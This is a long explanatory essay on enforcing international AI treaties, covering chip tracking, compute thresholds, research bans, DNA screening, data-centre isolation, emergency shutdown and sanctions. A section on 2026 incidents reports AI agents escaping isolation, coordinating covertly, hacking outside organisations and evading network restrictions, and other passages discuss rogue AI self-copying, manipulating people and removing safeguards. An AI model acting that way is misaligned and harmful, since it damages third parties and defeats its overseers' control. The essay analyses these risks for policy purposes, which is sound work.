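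In charges filed in March 2026, American prosecutors alleged shipments much larger than the traced ones. They said an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that about $510 million of these went to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. No court had ruled on the charges when Exame reported them. The office of Senator Mike Rounds, who introduced the whistleblower bill, cites reports of at least eight smuggling networks that each handled more than $100 million in transactions.

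These figures are probably a minimum, because successful smuggling leaves few records. At the same price per chip, $510 million would buy about 16,000 H100s, though the real number would be lower because servers contain other costly parts. If the allegation is true, one scheme moved roughly as many chips in a few weeks as Plan A's search would miss out of every million.

Current smuggling does not show how many chips would escape tracking under a treaty, because American controls are now meant to keep chips out of China, while under either plan China's government would help search for them. But smuggled chips have false or missing sales records, and Plan A relies on customer records to find chips outside giant data centres.

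## Why monitoring tends to spread from data centres to people and ideas

A limit on training compute only indirectly limits what a model can do. Researchers keep finding model designs and training methods that achieve the same ability with less computation, so a fixed limit, such as the MIRI agreement's proposed ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP, allows more capable models every year. Governments that rely on such a limit eventually have to choose between accepting these more capable models and extending their control to smaller machines, published models and research.

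### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Suppose a model of a given ability takes C FLOP to train today, and better methods divide that figure by g every year. After t years the same ability takes C/gᵗ FLOP. Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for t gives the time until developers can train such a model without crossing the limit:

t = ln(C/T) / ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If C is that figure and T is 10²⁴ FLOP, C/T is 500. If g is 3, the result is ln 500 / ln 3, or 6.21 / 1.10, which is about 5.7 years.

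Grok 4 did not cause a catastrophe, so the more important date is when developers could train a much more capable model while staying under the compute threshold. The table therefore includes a hypothetical model that would take 100 times as much compute as Grok 4. The last column shows how much time governments would gain by cutting the threshold to a tenth.

| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Grok 4's ability fits under 10²⁴ FLOP after | The hypothetical model fits after | Time gained by a tenfold cut |
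|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.7 years | 9.8 years | 2.1 years |
| 6 | 3.5 years | 6.0 years | 1.3 years |
| 16 | 2.2 years | 3.9 years | 10 months |
| 60 | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 7 months |

The rate of 3 comes from Scher and colleagues, who cite a yearly fall of two-thirds, a historical average from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues. CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimates that the price of training a model of a given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year, through both cheaper hardware and better methods. Scott Alexander, in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, puts the yearly fall in the price of computing power at 30 per cent. Combined with a threefold gain in methods, that comes to slightly more than fourfold a year, which is consistent with the CNAS figure.

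The higher rates in the table show how quickly the protection would shrink if progress were faster than average, as it sometimes is. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. The price of running models has fallen even faster, by about fortyfold a year according to Alexander, but it is a poor guide to g because cheaper chips and competition between companies also affect it.

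The formula could also be too pessimistic, because some improvements work only in very large training runs and would do little for a small hidden cluster. A participant in the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan estimated, without giving a source, that such improvements account for about 90 per cent of all progress in methods.

Every row of the table falls short of the decades the MIRI team thinks a halt might need. For the threshold to prevent models as capable as Grok 4 for twenty years, g would have to fall to about 1.36, meaning that the efficiency of methods would grow by 36 per cent a year instead of tripling.

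### Training on scattered machines

Thresholds are easier to enforce if large training runs happen in large data centres. Developers can instead split a run between machines connected over the internet, but slow connections and limited memory make each small machine much less useful than one would expect from its speed. Alexander reports that the largest successful decentralised run so far reached only about 0.1 per cent of the scale of a frontier model, and it used specialised AI chips.

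If Grok 4 is the frontier, 0.1 per cent of frontier training compute is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is half the level at which the MIRI agreement would ban training and fifty times the level at which inspectors would begin to monitor it. A distributed run slightly more than twice that size would break the treaty without using any building that looks like a data centre from above. The treaty's hardware limit would cover the scattered chips, but inspectors would have to find them first. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research into training methods that work across unmonitored sites.

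### Lower thresholds

Governments could lower the limits as methods improve. If methods keep improving at the historical rate, the MIRI agreement's limit of 16 H100s for unmonitored hardware would have to fall to about five after one year and to a single chip after two and a half. After that, the limit would begin to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and write that it is "certainly not morally desirable to do so".

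As companies spend more on computing, more of their models cross any fixed training-compute threshold. Epoch AI concludes that regulators who use such thresholds, as the European Union does in its AI Act, must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. Raising it makes sense for a regulator who wants to concentrate on the largest models, but it would defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach.

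### Phones and home computers

Plan A also considers consumer hardware. It estimates that someone who linked 5 to 10 per cent of the world's phones and computers could train one frontier model. Alexander can barely imagine the Chinese government organising this, and thinks it could not do so in secret.

The authors worry more about a future in which AI sets off an economic boom and factories produce far more devices. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, they would consider cap-and-trade, in which governments limit total production and manufacturers trade permits, and redesigning consumer chips so that they cannot train AI. Governments could also combine the two by exempting redesigned chips from the cap. Without a boom, production would reach about twice its current level in the mid-2030s.

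Alexander stresses that nobody would lose a laptop or need a licence to buy one. Buyers would in effect pay a tax until the redesigned chips arrived, which is a much lighter burden than inspecting private homes. However, the 5 to 10 per cent estimate holds only for today's methods. If methods kept improving threefold a year, after five years the same model would take 1/243 of the computation, or between 0.02 and 0.04 per cent of today's devices. That is still on the order of a million machines, but they would be far easier to gather unnoticed. A cap on devices would therefore give lasting protection only if Plan A also slowed the improvement of methods, which it tries to do.

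Redesigned chips would also reduce people's control over computers they own, which would be unable to do certain calculations because two governments had agreed to block them. Some opponents would accept limits only on hardware too powerful to run at home, and only if the limits never extended to home computers. No government could promise this and also keep a given ability out of reach while methods continued to improve, because that ability would require less and less computing power.

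### Open-weight models

Plan A would ban the training of new open-weight models after 2030. Developers build safeguards into a model, such as refusals to help with cyberattacks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that people who have the parameters can bypass these safeguards with further training. They can also use "jailbreaks", inputs that cause the model to break its rules. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can at least add new protections or withdraw it.

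The ban would apply to large companies, and nobody would search private computers for models already in circulation. Alexander thinks the ban might have little downside in practice. Recent open-weight models cost over $100 million each to train, and he doubts that companies would give away a model that had cost them $10 billion. Most open-weight models are Chinese, so the outcome depends largely on Beijing's policy. In July 2026 Xi Jinping reaffirmed China's open-source strategy in a speech in Shanghai. Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* cites a Reuters report from the same month that his government was considering restrictions on highly capable models, which could include limits on open-weight releases.

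Supporters of open models argue that banning them would make the world less safe. An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argues that people who defend computer systems need models as capable as the attackers' own, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Microsoft has a commercial interest in the rules for AI, but NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, raises some similar concerns, warning that restrictions would make advanced models less transparent and could slow AI safety research. NTIA also says restrictions could make it harder for hostile states and other groups to develop dangerous systems.

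Alexander concedes that the ban is a real loss of freedom. Plan A tries to make up for it by requiring companies to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with enough compute could build something comparable. He worries that a less idealistic government might adopt the ban without the publishing requirement, which would leave the most capable AI with a few companies.

He also says the ban has nothing to do with surveillance, because Chinese companies would stop training such models. This is true as long as only large companies can train them. If a university laboratory could train one on modest hardware, the ban would become a rule about what individuals may upload, and officials would have to watch the places where people share files.

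### Restrictions on research

The MIRI agreement is meant to stop AI methods from improving. It would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with work on better AI chips and ways to manufacture them. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, climate models or self-driving cars, could continue. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which restricted research to ban and which to allow under monitoring. Member states would have to prevent anyone from funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

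Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to keep the halt in place. Besides steady progress and sudden jumps, they worry that an approach other than today's deep learning could succeed with far less computing power, which would make tracking chips much less protective. The draft therefore leaves room to restrict other fields later, including brain-inspired AI and the mapping of connections between brain cells, and the technical body could change the restrictions as circumstances changed. This flexibility is useful when nobody knows where the next breakthrough will come from, but it would leave researchers unsure which work would remain legal.

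The number of people affected depends on where officials draw that boundary. Scher and colleagues added up the contributors named in reports on six leading models and got 2,708. They raised this to about 5,000 to allow for companies that don't publish lists. Only a few hundred of these people may be critical to frontier development. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with the computing budget for a frontier model. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million. Millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, but the team expects only thousands or tens of thousands could contribute to the banned research.

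Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punished violations. American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics, perhaps with an observer from the researcher's own country, and would track where they worked. Auditors from both countries would be based in selected organisations, such as former AI laboratories. Anyone who accidentally made a forbidden discovery would have a secure way to report it.

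Whistleblowers, their relatives and their close associates would have legal protection, and any contract that forbade whistleblowers to report violations would be void. Governments could also offer whistleblowers money and asylum. Penalties "may need to be severe", and the team suggests that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

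Scher and colleagues think a determined intelligence service would probably notice a large secret project, but they admit that a new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary hardware. Interviews and job records would probably reveal little about such a group, so officials looking for it would be tempted to read private messages and search home computers. The draft calls for neither, and the team wants verification to be non-invasive, but a government that believed one missed discovery could end humanity would find it hard to keep to those limits.

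The restrictions could still work without catching everyone. Most researchers want a legal job and a salary, so the MIRI team would start by restricting funding and publication. If this only cut the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency from 3 times to 1.5 times, the time until a model as capable as Grok 4 could be trained below the compute threshold would rise from 5.7 years to about 15. However, this assumes smooth progress, and one large discovery could wipe out much of the extra time.

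### The precedent of nuclear secrecy

American law already treats some scientific ideas as secret from the moment someone has them, a doctrine known as "born secret". Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons or producing the material for them is restricted unless the government decides to release it. Most other official secrets become secret only when the government classifies them, but nuclear data is restricted automatically, so a private scientist who has never worked for the state can create it, even by accident. Disclosing it without authorisation can lead to a fine or prison.

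The courts have never settled the constitutionality of the "born secret" doctrine, which treats information about nuclear weapons as classified from the moment it exists. In 1979 the government sued to stop *The Progressive* from publishing what the magazine called the secret of the hydrogen bomb. The Supreme Court might eventually have decided whether the doctrine violates the right to free speech, but the government dropped the case as moot. A law against publishing AI research would therefore have a precedent that has lasted 80 years, but without a clear ruling in its favour.

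Scher and colleagues cite nuclear secrecy to show that governments can restrict research, and they would give their treaty body a role similar to that of the American officials who decide what counts as a nuclear secret. But preventing the spread of bombs depends much less on secrecy, because someone who learns how to design one still has to get the nuclear material. With a sufficiently efficient AI method, there would be no comparable second barrier, because anyone who knew the method could use hardware already on sale.

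The government also controlled most important nuclear work in 1946, whereas companies and universities around the world already share knowledge about AI. The team acknowledges that this makes a ban harder. Cryptography may be a closer comparison, because it is also mathematics and software that private researchers can develop. The United States used arms-export rules to hold back private development and use of cryptography until 1996.

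Nuclear law also became less strict in 1954, when Congress amended the Act to give private companies access to some restricted information, because a civilian nuclear industry could not develop without it. AI companies would probably press for similar exceptions, and each one would make the ban harder to police.

### Publishing research instead

Plan A is meant to avoid this kind of control. It would slow the improvement of methods where that is easy and complete its main work before the remaining progress makes the agreement unenforceable. *Introducing Plan A* explains that once hardware of the kind found in universities can train a dangerous model, neither government can be sure that the other isn't hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Stopping progress in methods entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown, so the plan accepts that the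 agreement can be enforced for only a decade or two.

In the meantime, the plan would make AI research public. Under the proposal in *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026), to a first approximation, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher could see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Governments that disliked a line of research could then negotiate a ban on it. Openness is also meant to check power. Companies would have less reason to race to find better methods if rivals could immediately copy them.

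Openness could also speed up progress. One critic in the AI Futures Project's discussion noted that Google published the transformer design and that OpenAI and Anthropic built their success on it. Published methods could help people improve open-weight models already in circulation. This critic would limit advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances, and would ideally make it illegal to start an AI laboratory, pay AI researchers or train new AI researchers.

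One of Plan A's authors worried about the effect on public judgement but was open to stricter measures if they had political support and the harm could be reduced. Another participant asked what would happen if researchers working under such secrecy discovered an extremely efficient method. The US and Chinese governments would both know the method, and each could run superintelligent systems without the other finding out. The critic agreed that this would still be very bad, and defended secrecy mainly as a way to buy time.

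Other opponents think even Plan A goes too far, and Alexander reports that several called its chip rules an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". He accepts that enforcement can spread well beyond its original target, as when the American ban on cocaine led to unannounced police raids and street searches. But he compares Plan A's chip rules to the rules for prescription drugs such as Xanax, which mostly burden factories, pharmacies, doctors and patients and have not created a police state.

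The comparison works while a few large companies make and hold nearly all the chips that matter. If an ordinary computer could train a dangerous model, the controls would be more like the ban on cocaine, because officials would be searching for something anyone could keep at home. Plan A's time limit is meant to prevent this, but it works only if researchers learn to make superintelligence safe within those ten or twenty years. If they need longer, governments will again have to decide whether to let the controls lapse or extend them to people's computers and research.

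## Limiting what AI systems can reach in the physical world

Some chips will escape any search, and researchers may find methods that no treaty covers. A second kind of control is therefore meant to limit what a dangerous AI system could do if one is built. Software can't release a virus or build a factory without a supplier, a machine, a network connection or a willing person, and governments can restrict access to some of these. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, distinguishes an AI system's motives from the options open to it. Developers can try to train a system to have no harmful motives, and they can also keep harmful actions out of its reach.

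Security measures can confine an AI system or protect the things it might attack. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* gives a reason to prefer the second approach: well-defended targets would also be safe from an obedient superintelligence controlled by a hostile state or an ambitious company, and from open-weight models, which nobody can confine.

### Orders for synthetic DNA

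Making a virus or toxin from a computer design requires DNA, which laboratories commonly order from specialised suppliers by submitting a sequence and some customer details. According to *CRC-Screen* (2026), members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, use software to compare each sequence with lists of known pathogens and toxins. Staff review flagged orders and sometimes ask the customer for a further declaration.

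Suppliers began these checks voluntarily. In 2024 a White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from suppliers that screen their orders, but it didn't apply to people who spent their own money. In May 2025 an executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework.

The software looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, so it has two weaknesses. Very short pieces of DNA contain too little information for a reliable match, and an AI-designed protein can work like a known toxin while having a rather different sequence. Wittmann and colleagues tested four screening systems against such designs in 2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that existing methods did not reliably catch them, and that revised versions did substantially better. Wittmann and colleagues found that the revised versions caught about 97 per cent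 of the designs most likely to work. That figure relies on computer predictions of which designs would work. It also covers only the software, and suppliers' practices still vary a great deal.

Benchtop synthesizers, which let a laboratory make its own DNA, are a bigger problem. Their owners don't order from a supplier, so nobody checks the sequence or the customer, or notices a suspicious pattern across several orders. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends building tamper-resistant screening into the machines, along with user authorisation, audits and regular software updates. Screening would then happen in every laboratory that owns a synthesizer instead of at a few companies, much as limits on compute extend to smaller machines when training methods improve.

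Plan A does not rely on treating the victims of an engineered disease. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the plan's claim that biological weapons strongly favour the attacker. The plan recommends substantial defences but describes prevention as much better.

### Laboratories that take instructions online

Some laboratories run experiments with robotic equipment for customers who send instructions over the internet. An AI system with an account and a means of payment might use one without dealing with a scientist. The laboratory's owner can check the customer and the procedure, much as a DNA supplier can check the customer and the sequence ordered. But procedures are harder to screen than DNA sequences, because a dangerous experiment can consist mostly of steps that harmless research also uses.

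The check can also be built into the software that designs the experiment. *PEN-STACK* (2026) describes a set of tools for AI systems that work on genomes, with a screen that runs before any instructions can leave the system. The developers tried the screen on eight designs. It passed four medical treatments, refused or flagged three known hazards, and referred the eighth design, which was meant to make a disease spread more easily, to a human reviewer. The developers had used the same eight designs to specify the rules, so the perfect score shows only that the program follows them. They have not measured how often it would miss an unfamiliar threat or block legitimate work. The screen also does not cover people who use other software.

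### Robots and automated factories

Robots would let AI systems do physical work without human help. Plan A would limit how fast the number of robots could grow and confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all the countries in the deal would monitor.

*Introducing Plan A* gives two reasons for the zones. Somebody could use the technology behind a cancer cure to make a biological weapon, and one country could outgrow its rival quickly enough to crush it. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and the Chinese economy by 100 per cent, the ratio of the American economy to the Chinese one would grow by a factor of 1.25 (2.5/2) every year, and by a factor of about nine (1.25¹⁰) over ten years.

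The limits would still allow enormous growth. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review, quotes a ceiling of fourfold growth a year in the production of robots and computing power. In 2032 the United States could have 80 million robots, and companies would trade the permits for about $200,000 each. (The AI Futures Project was still correcting the scenario in late September, according to Timewell's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026), so these figures may differ between versions.)

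At that price, permits for 80 million robots would be worth $16 trillion. An unregistered robot would save its operator $200,000, several times the price of an H100, and people already smuggle H100s. Inspectors would also lack an advantage they have with chips, because no single company makes most of the world's robots the way TSMC makes most of the advanced processors. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the country's manufacturing base as vast and diverse.

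The reviewer expects the robot cap to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A per-person limit would shrink China's lead in robots, but the United States would object to a limit based on how many each country already had. Negotiators would also have to agree on what counts as a robot. The reviewer suggests leaving the cap out of the main agreement for a year or two because its main security purpose, stopping a country from quickly rebuilding its chip factories if the deal collapsed, matters little at the start.

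Nobody has tried such a system, and some of the verification layers that work for data centres would be weaker here. China is planning "dark factories", where smart robots work autonomously. A factory without workers has no whistleblowers and few people for inspectors to interview. MERICS also lists closing gaps in Beijing's surveillance infrastructure among the possible uses of this technology, so the state could use the machines under inspection to watch people.

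### The connections of data centres

A dangerous model inside a secure building could escape by sending a copy of itself elsewhere, or thieves could steal a copy. The model's size makes both harder. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on 21 experts, points out that a leading model's parameters take up terabytes. Nobody can memorise that much data or pass it on in conversation, as people can with an idea, and it is difficult to move unnoticed.

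Plan A would make it harder still by giving data centres such slow outside connections that copying a model would take decades. The time depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection:

t = S / (f × r)

Here S is the model's size in bits, r is the number of bits per second that can leave the building, and f is the share of that traffic an intruder could use without anyone noticing. An intruder who controlled all the traffic on a connection of 10 billion bits per second could steal a one-terabyte model (8 × 10¹² bits) in 13 minutes. To make the theft take 25 years, the intruder would have to be limited to about 10,000 bits per second.

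That is roughly 200 words of plain text per second. If guards could be sure that an intruder would never control more than 1 per cent of the traffic, the whole building could send out 20,000 words per second, enough for about 500 conversations at 40 words per second each. This might suit a research centre, but it would severely limit a company with millions of customers, and under Plan A, AI systems are also meant to be available to everyone in the world. The limit would rise in proportion to the size of the model, and operators could serve more people by opening more data centres, each needing its own guards.

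A slow connection is at least easy to inspect, because its protection comes from a cable's limited capacity rather than from a program that has to recognise an attack. Under Plan A, everyone who enters or leaves would also be searched for things like USB drives, and AI systems from other companies and countries would watch what each model does. People would review anything suspicious, and teams would keep trying to break the security. Alexander concedes that none of this would contain a true superintelligence. The plan is to use these measures on systems about as capable as the best human minds, and to build nothing stronger until researchers know how to make it safe.

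Today's laboratories are some way from meeting this standard. In *Security*, Thiergart (May 2025) described a task force of around 40 people from across the industry that hoped to make "security level 5" available to American AI laboratories within three years. Level 5 is the highest level on a scale that RAND, an American research organisation, devised for protecting models from theft. It is meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

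A model that cannot leave the computers it runs on can still act outside them. A short message is enough to place an order or start a cyberattack, so a model that does useful work for people outside also has some means of doing harm there.

### The incidents of 2026

Several times in 2026, AI companies' agents reached systems they were not supposed to access. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had supposedly isolated them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

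Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. OpenAI later paused part of its training for two weeks.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests that staff had set up incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents went back to April and that malicious software from one model had run on 15 systems. On 20 September an OpenAI agent got past network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of tools by its most capable models.

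Both companies had strong commercial reasons to prevent such incidents and more access to their agents' records than any outside inspector would have. OpenAI still took a week to trace an attack to its own agents, and Anthropic's incidents began about three months before the public heard of them. This is good evidence that the isolation that laboratories use now is unreliable. It is weaker evidence about the stricter isolation in Plan A, which nobody has built. However, a slow cable alone might not have helped, because breaking into a computer can take far less data than copying a model.

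Delays like these would matter much more in an international crisis. In one of RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to work out who was behind the attack, because other countries' response would depend on it.

### Emergency shutdown

The authorities can shut down an AI system in one known building fairly easily by cutting the power. Plan A would eventually add a function to the chips that lets either the United States or China halt them, and would use cruder switches until that technology is ready.

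The operators of Claude and ChatGPT already run them in many data centres at once. Vox points out that a rogue system could quickly copy itself to every server it could reach, and that stopping it might then require shutting down much of the internet.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, examines what the United States could do in the worst case, in which a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and poses an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the American government. Vermeer considered only measures that might work worldwide and that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice, which ruled out cutting power to individual data centres.

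The most destructive option is to explode nuclear warheads high above the Earth. Each explosion would produce an electromagnetic pulse that creates high voltages in wires and can ruin electronics. At its peak of 50,000 volts per metre, even a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts. However, a metal-clad building without windows reduces the field to a tenth, and large data centres may be among the better-shielded buildings. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know how well the pulse would work without exploding a warhead.

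A single explosion would also produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take around 150 explosions. The explosions could wreck electricity grids that people need to survive and fight back, while the AI system might recover from backups or continue through shielded robots. Unless other nuclear powers received a warning and credible assurances, they would take the explosions for a first strike and might retaliate.

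Shutting down the internet would be less violent, and Vermeer considers three ways to do it. The most practical is to disable the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, and nine are headquartered in the United States. But other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for up to a day, and an AI system could use the numerical addresses directly.

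The government could instead take control of the largest network companies and make them withdraw the routes that internet traffic follows, but most of these companies are probably outside the United States. Physically disconnecting the cables would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The world has more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 or 20 busiest exchanges and key groups of cables would disrupt most traffic, but some would still get through on other routes.

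Any of these methods would do serious damage, because banks, emergency services, traffic control and industrial plants depend on the internet. The AI system would still survive on the machines it had already reached, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

Vermeer's last option is to fight the rogue system with other software. His "digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needs. A "hunter/killer AI" would look for copies of the rogue system and delete them. This approach would do less damage than the other options, and the hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue system had to find computing power where it could. But tight human control might constrain the hunter too much for it to win, and giving it enough independence might create a second rogue AI. Vermeer thinks this approach is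 more likely to work than the others, but calls it highly speculative.

He concludes that existing tools probably can't reliably stop an AI system that has spread worldwide, and that preventing such a crisis is therefore imperative. This supports early controls in general, but he did not compare kinds of prevention, so his conclusion does not favour chip tracking over, say, safety research. It also doesn't cover coordinated local shutdowns that governments could prepare together, which he deliberately left out. He thinks such preparation could make other options available.

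Vermeer writes that disconnecting the internet quickly at the physical level would probably require significantly restructuring it first. Building in that ability would create its own risk, because a government could also use it during an election or a protest.

### How much each check reveals about people

A checkpoint can be narrow when a dangerous project depends on something rare that few people have any other reason to buy. A DNA supplier, for example, learns who its customers are and what they order, but learns nothing about people who don't buy DNA, which is nearly everyone. Bostrom's "high-tech panopticon" would cover everyone, because the authorities would not know in advance who was dangerous or what that person needed.

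Checks on what people do with AI would be broad. A critic of the AI Futures Project's plan objects that its monitoring devices would let governments read almost everything that passes through AI models. The project expects people to rely on AI to run businesses, design products and plan political campaigns, so the critic compares the monitoring to giving the government access to every file on your computer. The plan includes zero data retention for some consumers, meaning the AI provider keeps no record of what they send or receive, but the critic sees nothing that would force governments to respect it.

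One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be worse under every alternative they had considered except a near-total pause. The author added that the plan would still work reasonably well if zero data retention covered much more of people's AI use. This suggests that much of the exposure is not essential to the plan. The objection to reading what people write to AI models is therefore much stronger than the objection to registering chips, which reveals little about anyone except the companies that own them.

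### Acting through people

An AI system could pay, persuade or trick someone into ordering the DNA or operating the robot for it, and that person might have no idea who was behind the request. Plan A would therefore test how good its models are at manipulating people, and make sure they are not good enough to persuade someone to let them out of a data centre.

This objection affects some checks more than others. A sequence check doesn't depend on who places the order, so a dangerous sequence should raise the same alarm whether it comes from an AI system or a respected biologist. A customer check is much weaker, because a respected biologist deceived by an AI system will pass it. Robot permits would also lose much of their value if an AI system could hire human workers instead. But relying on people is risky for the AI system, because any of them might become suspicious and call the police.

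To close this route, a government would have to look for the helpers, most obviously in payments and private messages. Some of this already happens. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander points out that his bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. AI companies also monitor conversations. OpenAI banned a user's account over posts about gun violence months before that user killed eight people in Canada in February 2026. About a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities, but the company's leaders decided that the posts did not indicate a credible or imminent plan.

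OpenAI had the relevant messages and staff who recognised the danger, and the attack still happened. Finding someone an AI system had deceived would be harder, because that person might never write anything threatening. A government determined not to miss anyone would have to collect far more information about ordinary people and act on much weaker suspicions, which would bring it close to Bostrom's panopticon.

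The alternative is to focus on the few materials and machines that a catastrophic plot requires, no matter who tries to obtain them. Most people would then fall outside the controls, but an AI system could still use people for fraud, blackmail or sabotage, none of which requires anything rare.

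## Stopping those who refuse: from sanctions to sabotage

Registers, inspections and research bans bind only the governments that accept them. A country might never join an agreement, leave it, or stay in and cheat. The MIRI agreement and Plan A both include threats against such countries, up to destroying data centres, but differ on who may carry them out and against whom.

### The steps in the MIRI agreement

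Members would first deny outsiders AI chips and the machines that make them. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could persuade nearly every other state to join, partly by offering security and access to permitted AI. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members would impose economic sanctions and visa bans, restrict its assets and appeal to the UN Security Council.

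The next steps, which the draft calls "Protective Actions," are sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. The draft describes them as a last resort, but a state could skip the milder steps in an emergency.

Any member state could take such action on credible evidence that a government or group was trying to build superintelligence, or was about to. The attacking state would have to explain publicly what it was attacking, why, and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to gain territory or resources or to change a regime, and would have to limit harm to civilians where practical. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

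The draft defines an attempt to build superintelligence very broadly, presuming that any unauthorised AI development above the agreed limits has that aim. Someone who repeated the training of DeepSeek-R1, which used about four times the permitted computation, would meet the definition even though the resulting model would be no better than one people already use. A fixed limit is easier to enforce than a judgement about intentions. The draft also requires an attack to be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing in a case like this, but the attacker would be the first to judge whether an attack met that requirement.

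Members could also attack a country that had left the agreement if it resumed forbidden work. To leave, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and spend that time handing over or disabling its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond any they could readily find in past treaties. They point to North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and continued its programme despite UN sanctions.

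The draft bases the right to attack on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether this permits force before an attack, and training a model is much further from an armed attack than massing troops on a border. A country that never signed the agreement would also not have consented to its terms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that its writers are not well versed in international law and expect experts to redraft it.

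### Who may order what

The members of the agreement's Executive Council would at first be the United States and China. Both would have to agree before the Council could take any active step, and either could veto a decision of the technical body that runs the agreement day to day.

A state that suspected another of cheating would first ask it for an explanation. The accused state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. If the answer was unsatisfactory, the complaining state could ask the Council for an inspection. The accused state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's approval.

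| Measure | Who can order it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent change to a compute limit or research ban | The technical body's Director-General | Lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it |
| Inspection of a suspected site | The Council, by consensus | Both sides must accept the inspectors; at most 20 inspections a year in one country |
| Surrender of hardware, or a call for sanctions | The Council, by consensus | Either founding member can block it |
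| Sabotage, seizure or a military strike | Any member state | The Council reviews it afterwards |

States therefore need the least permission for the most violent measures. Scher and colleagues set short deadlines, hoping that states will wait for a ruling, but accept that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

The procedure could work well against a small country that both great powers wanted to restrain, but it is much weaker when one accuses the other. Under the current draft, the accused power could refuse to approve an inspection of its territory and block a finding that it had broken the rules. The other power could then accept the situation, withdraw or act alone. If it attacked, it could presumably also block any finding that its attack was unjustified.

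### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, and the UN Security Council condemned it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist who studied Iraqi sources, concluded in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route but also prompted it to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. Ten years later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

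That programme ended only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War and had to let in UN inspectors. Iraq's failure to cooperate with them led to another bombing campaign in 1998. Governments can sincerely believe that they have credible evidence and still be wrong. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded to remove weapons of mass destruction that Iraq no longer had.

Iran's nuclear programme has survived several kinds of pressure. In 2010 Stuxnet, malicious software that the United States and Israel reportedly developed, destroyed many of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated the number at about 1,000. The attack killed nobody, but Iran replaced the machines, and the software spread to tens of thousands of computers in other countries. Sanctions and negotiation then produced a deal in 2015,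 under which Iran accepted limits on its programme. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped observing the limits.

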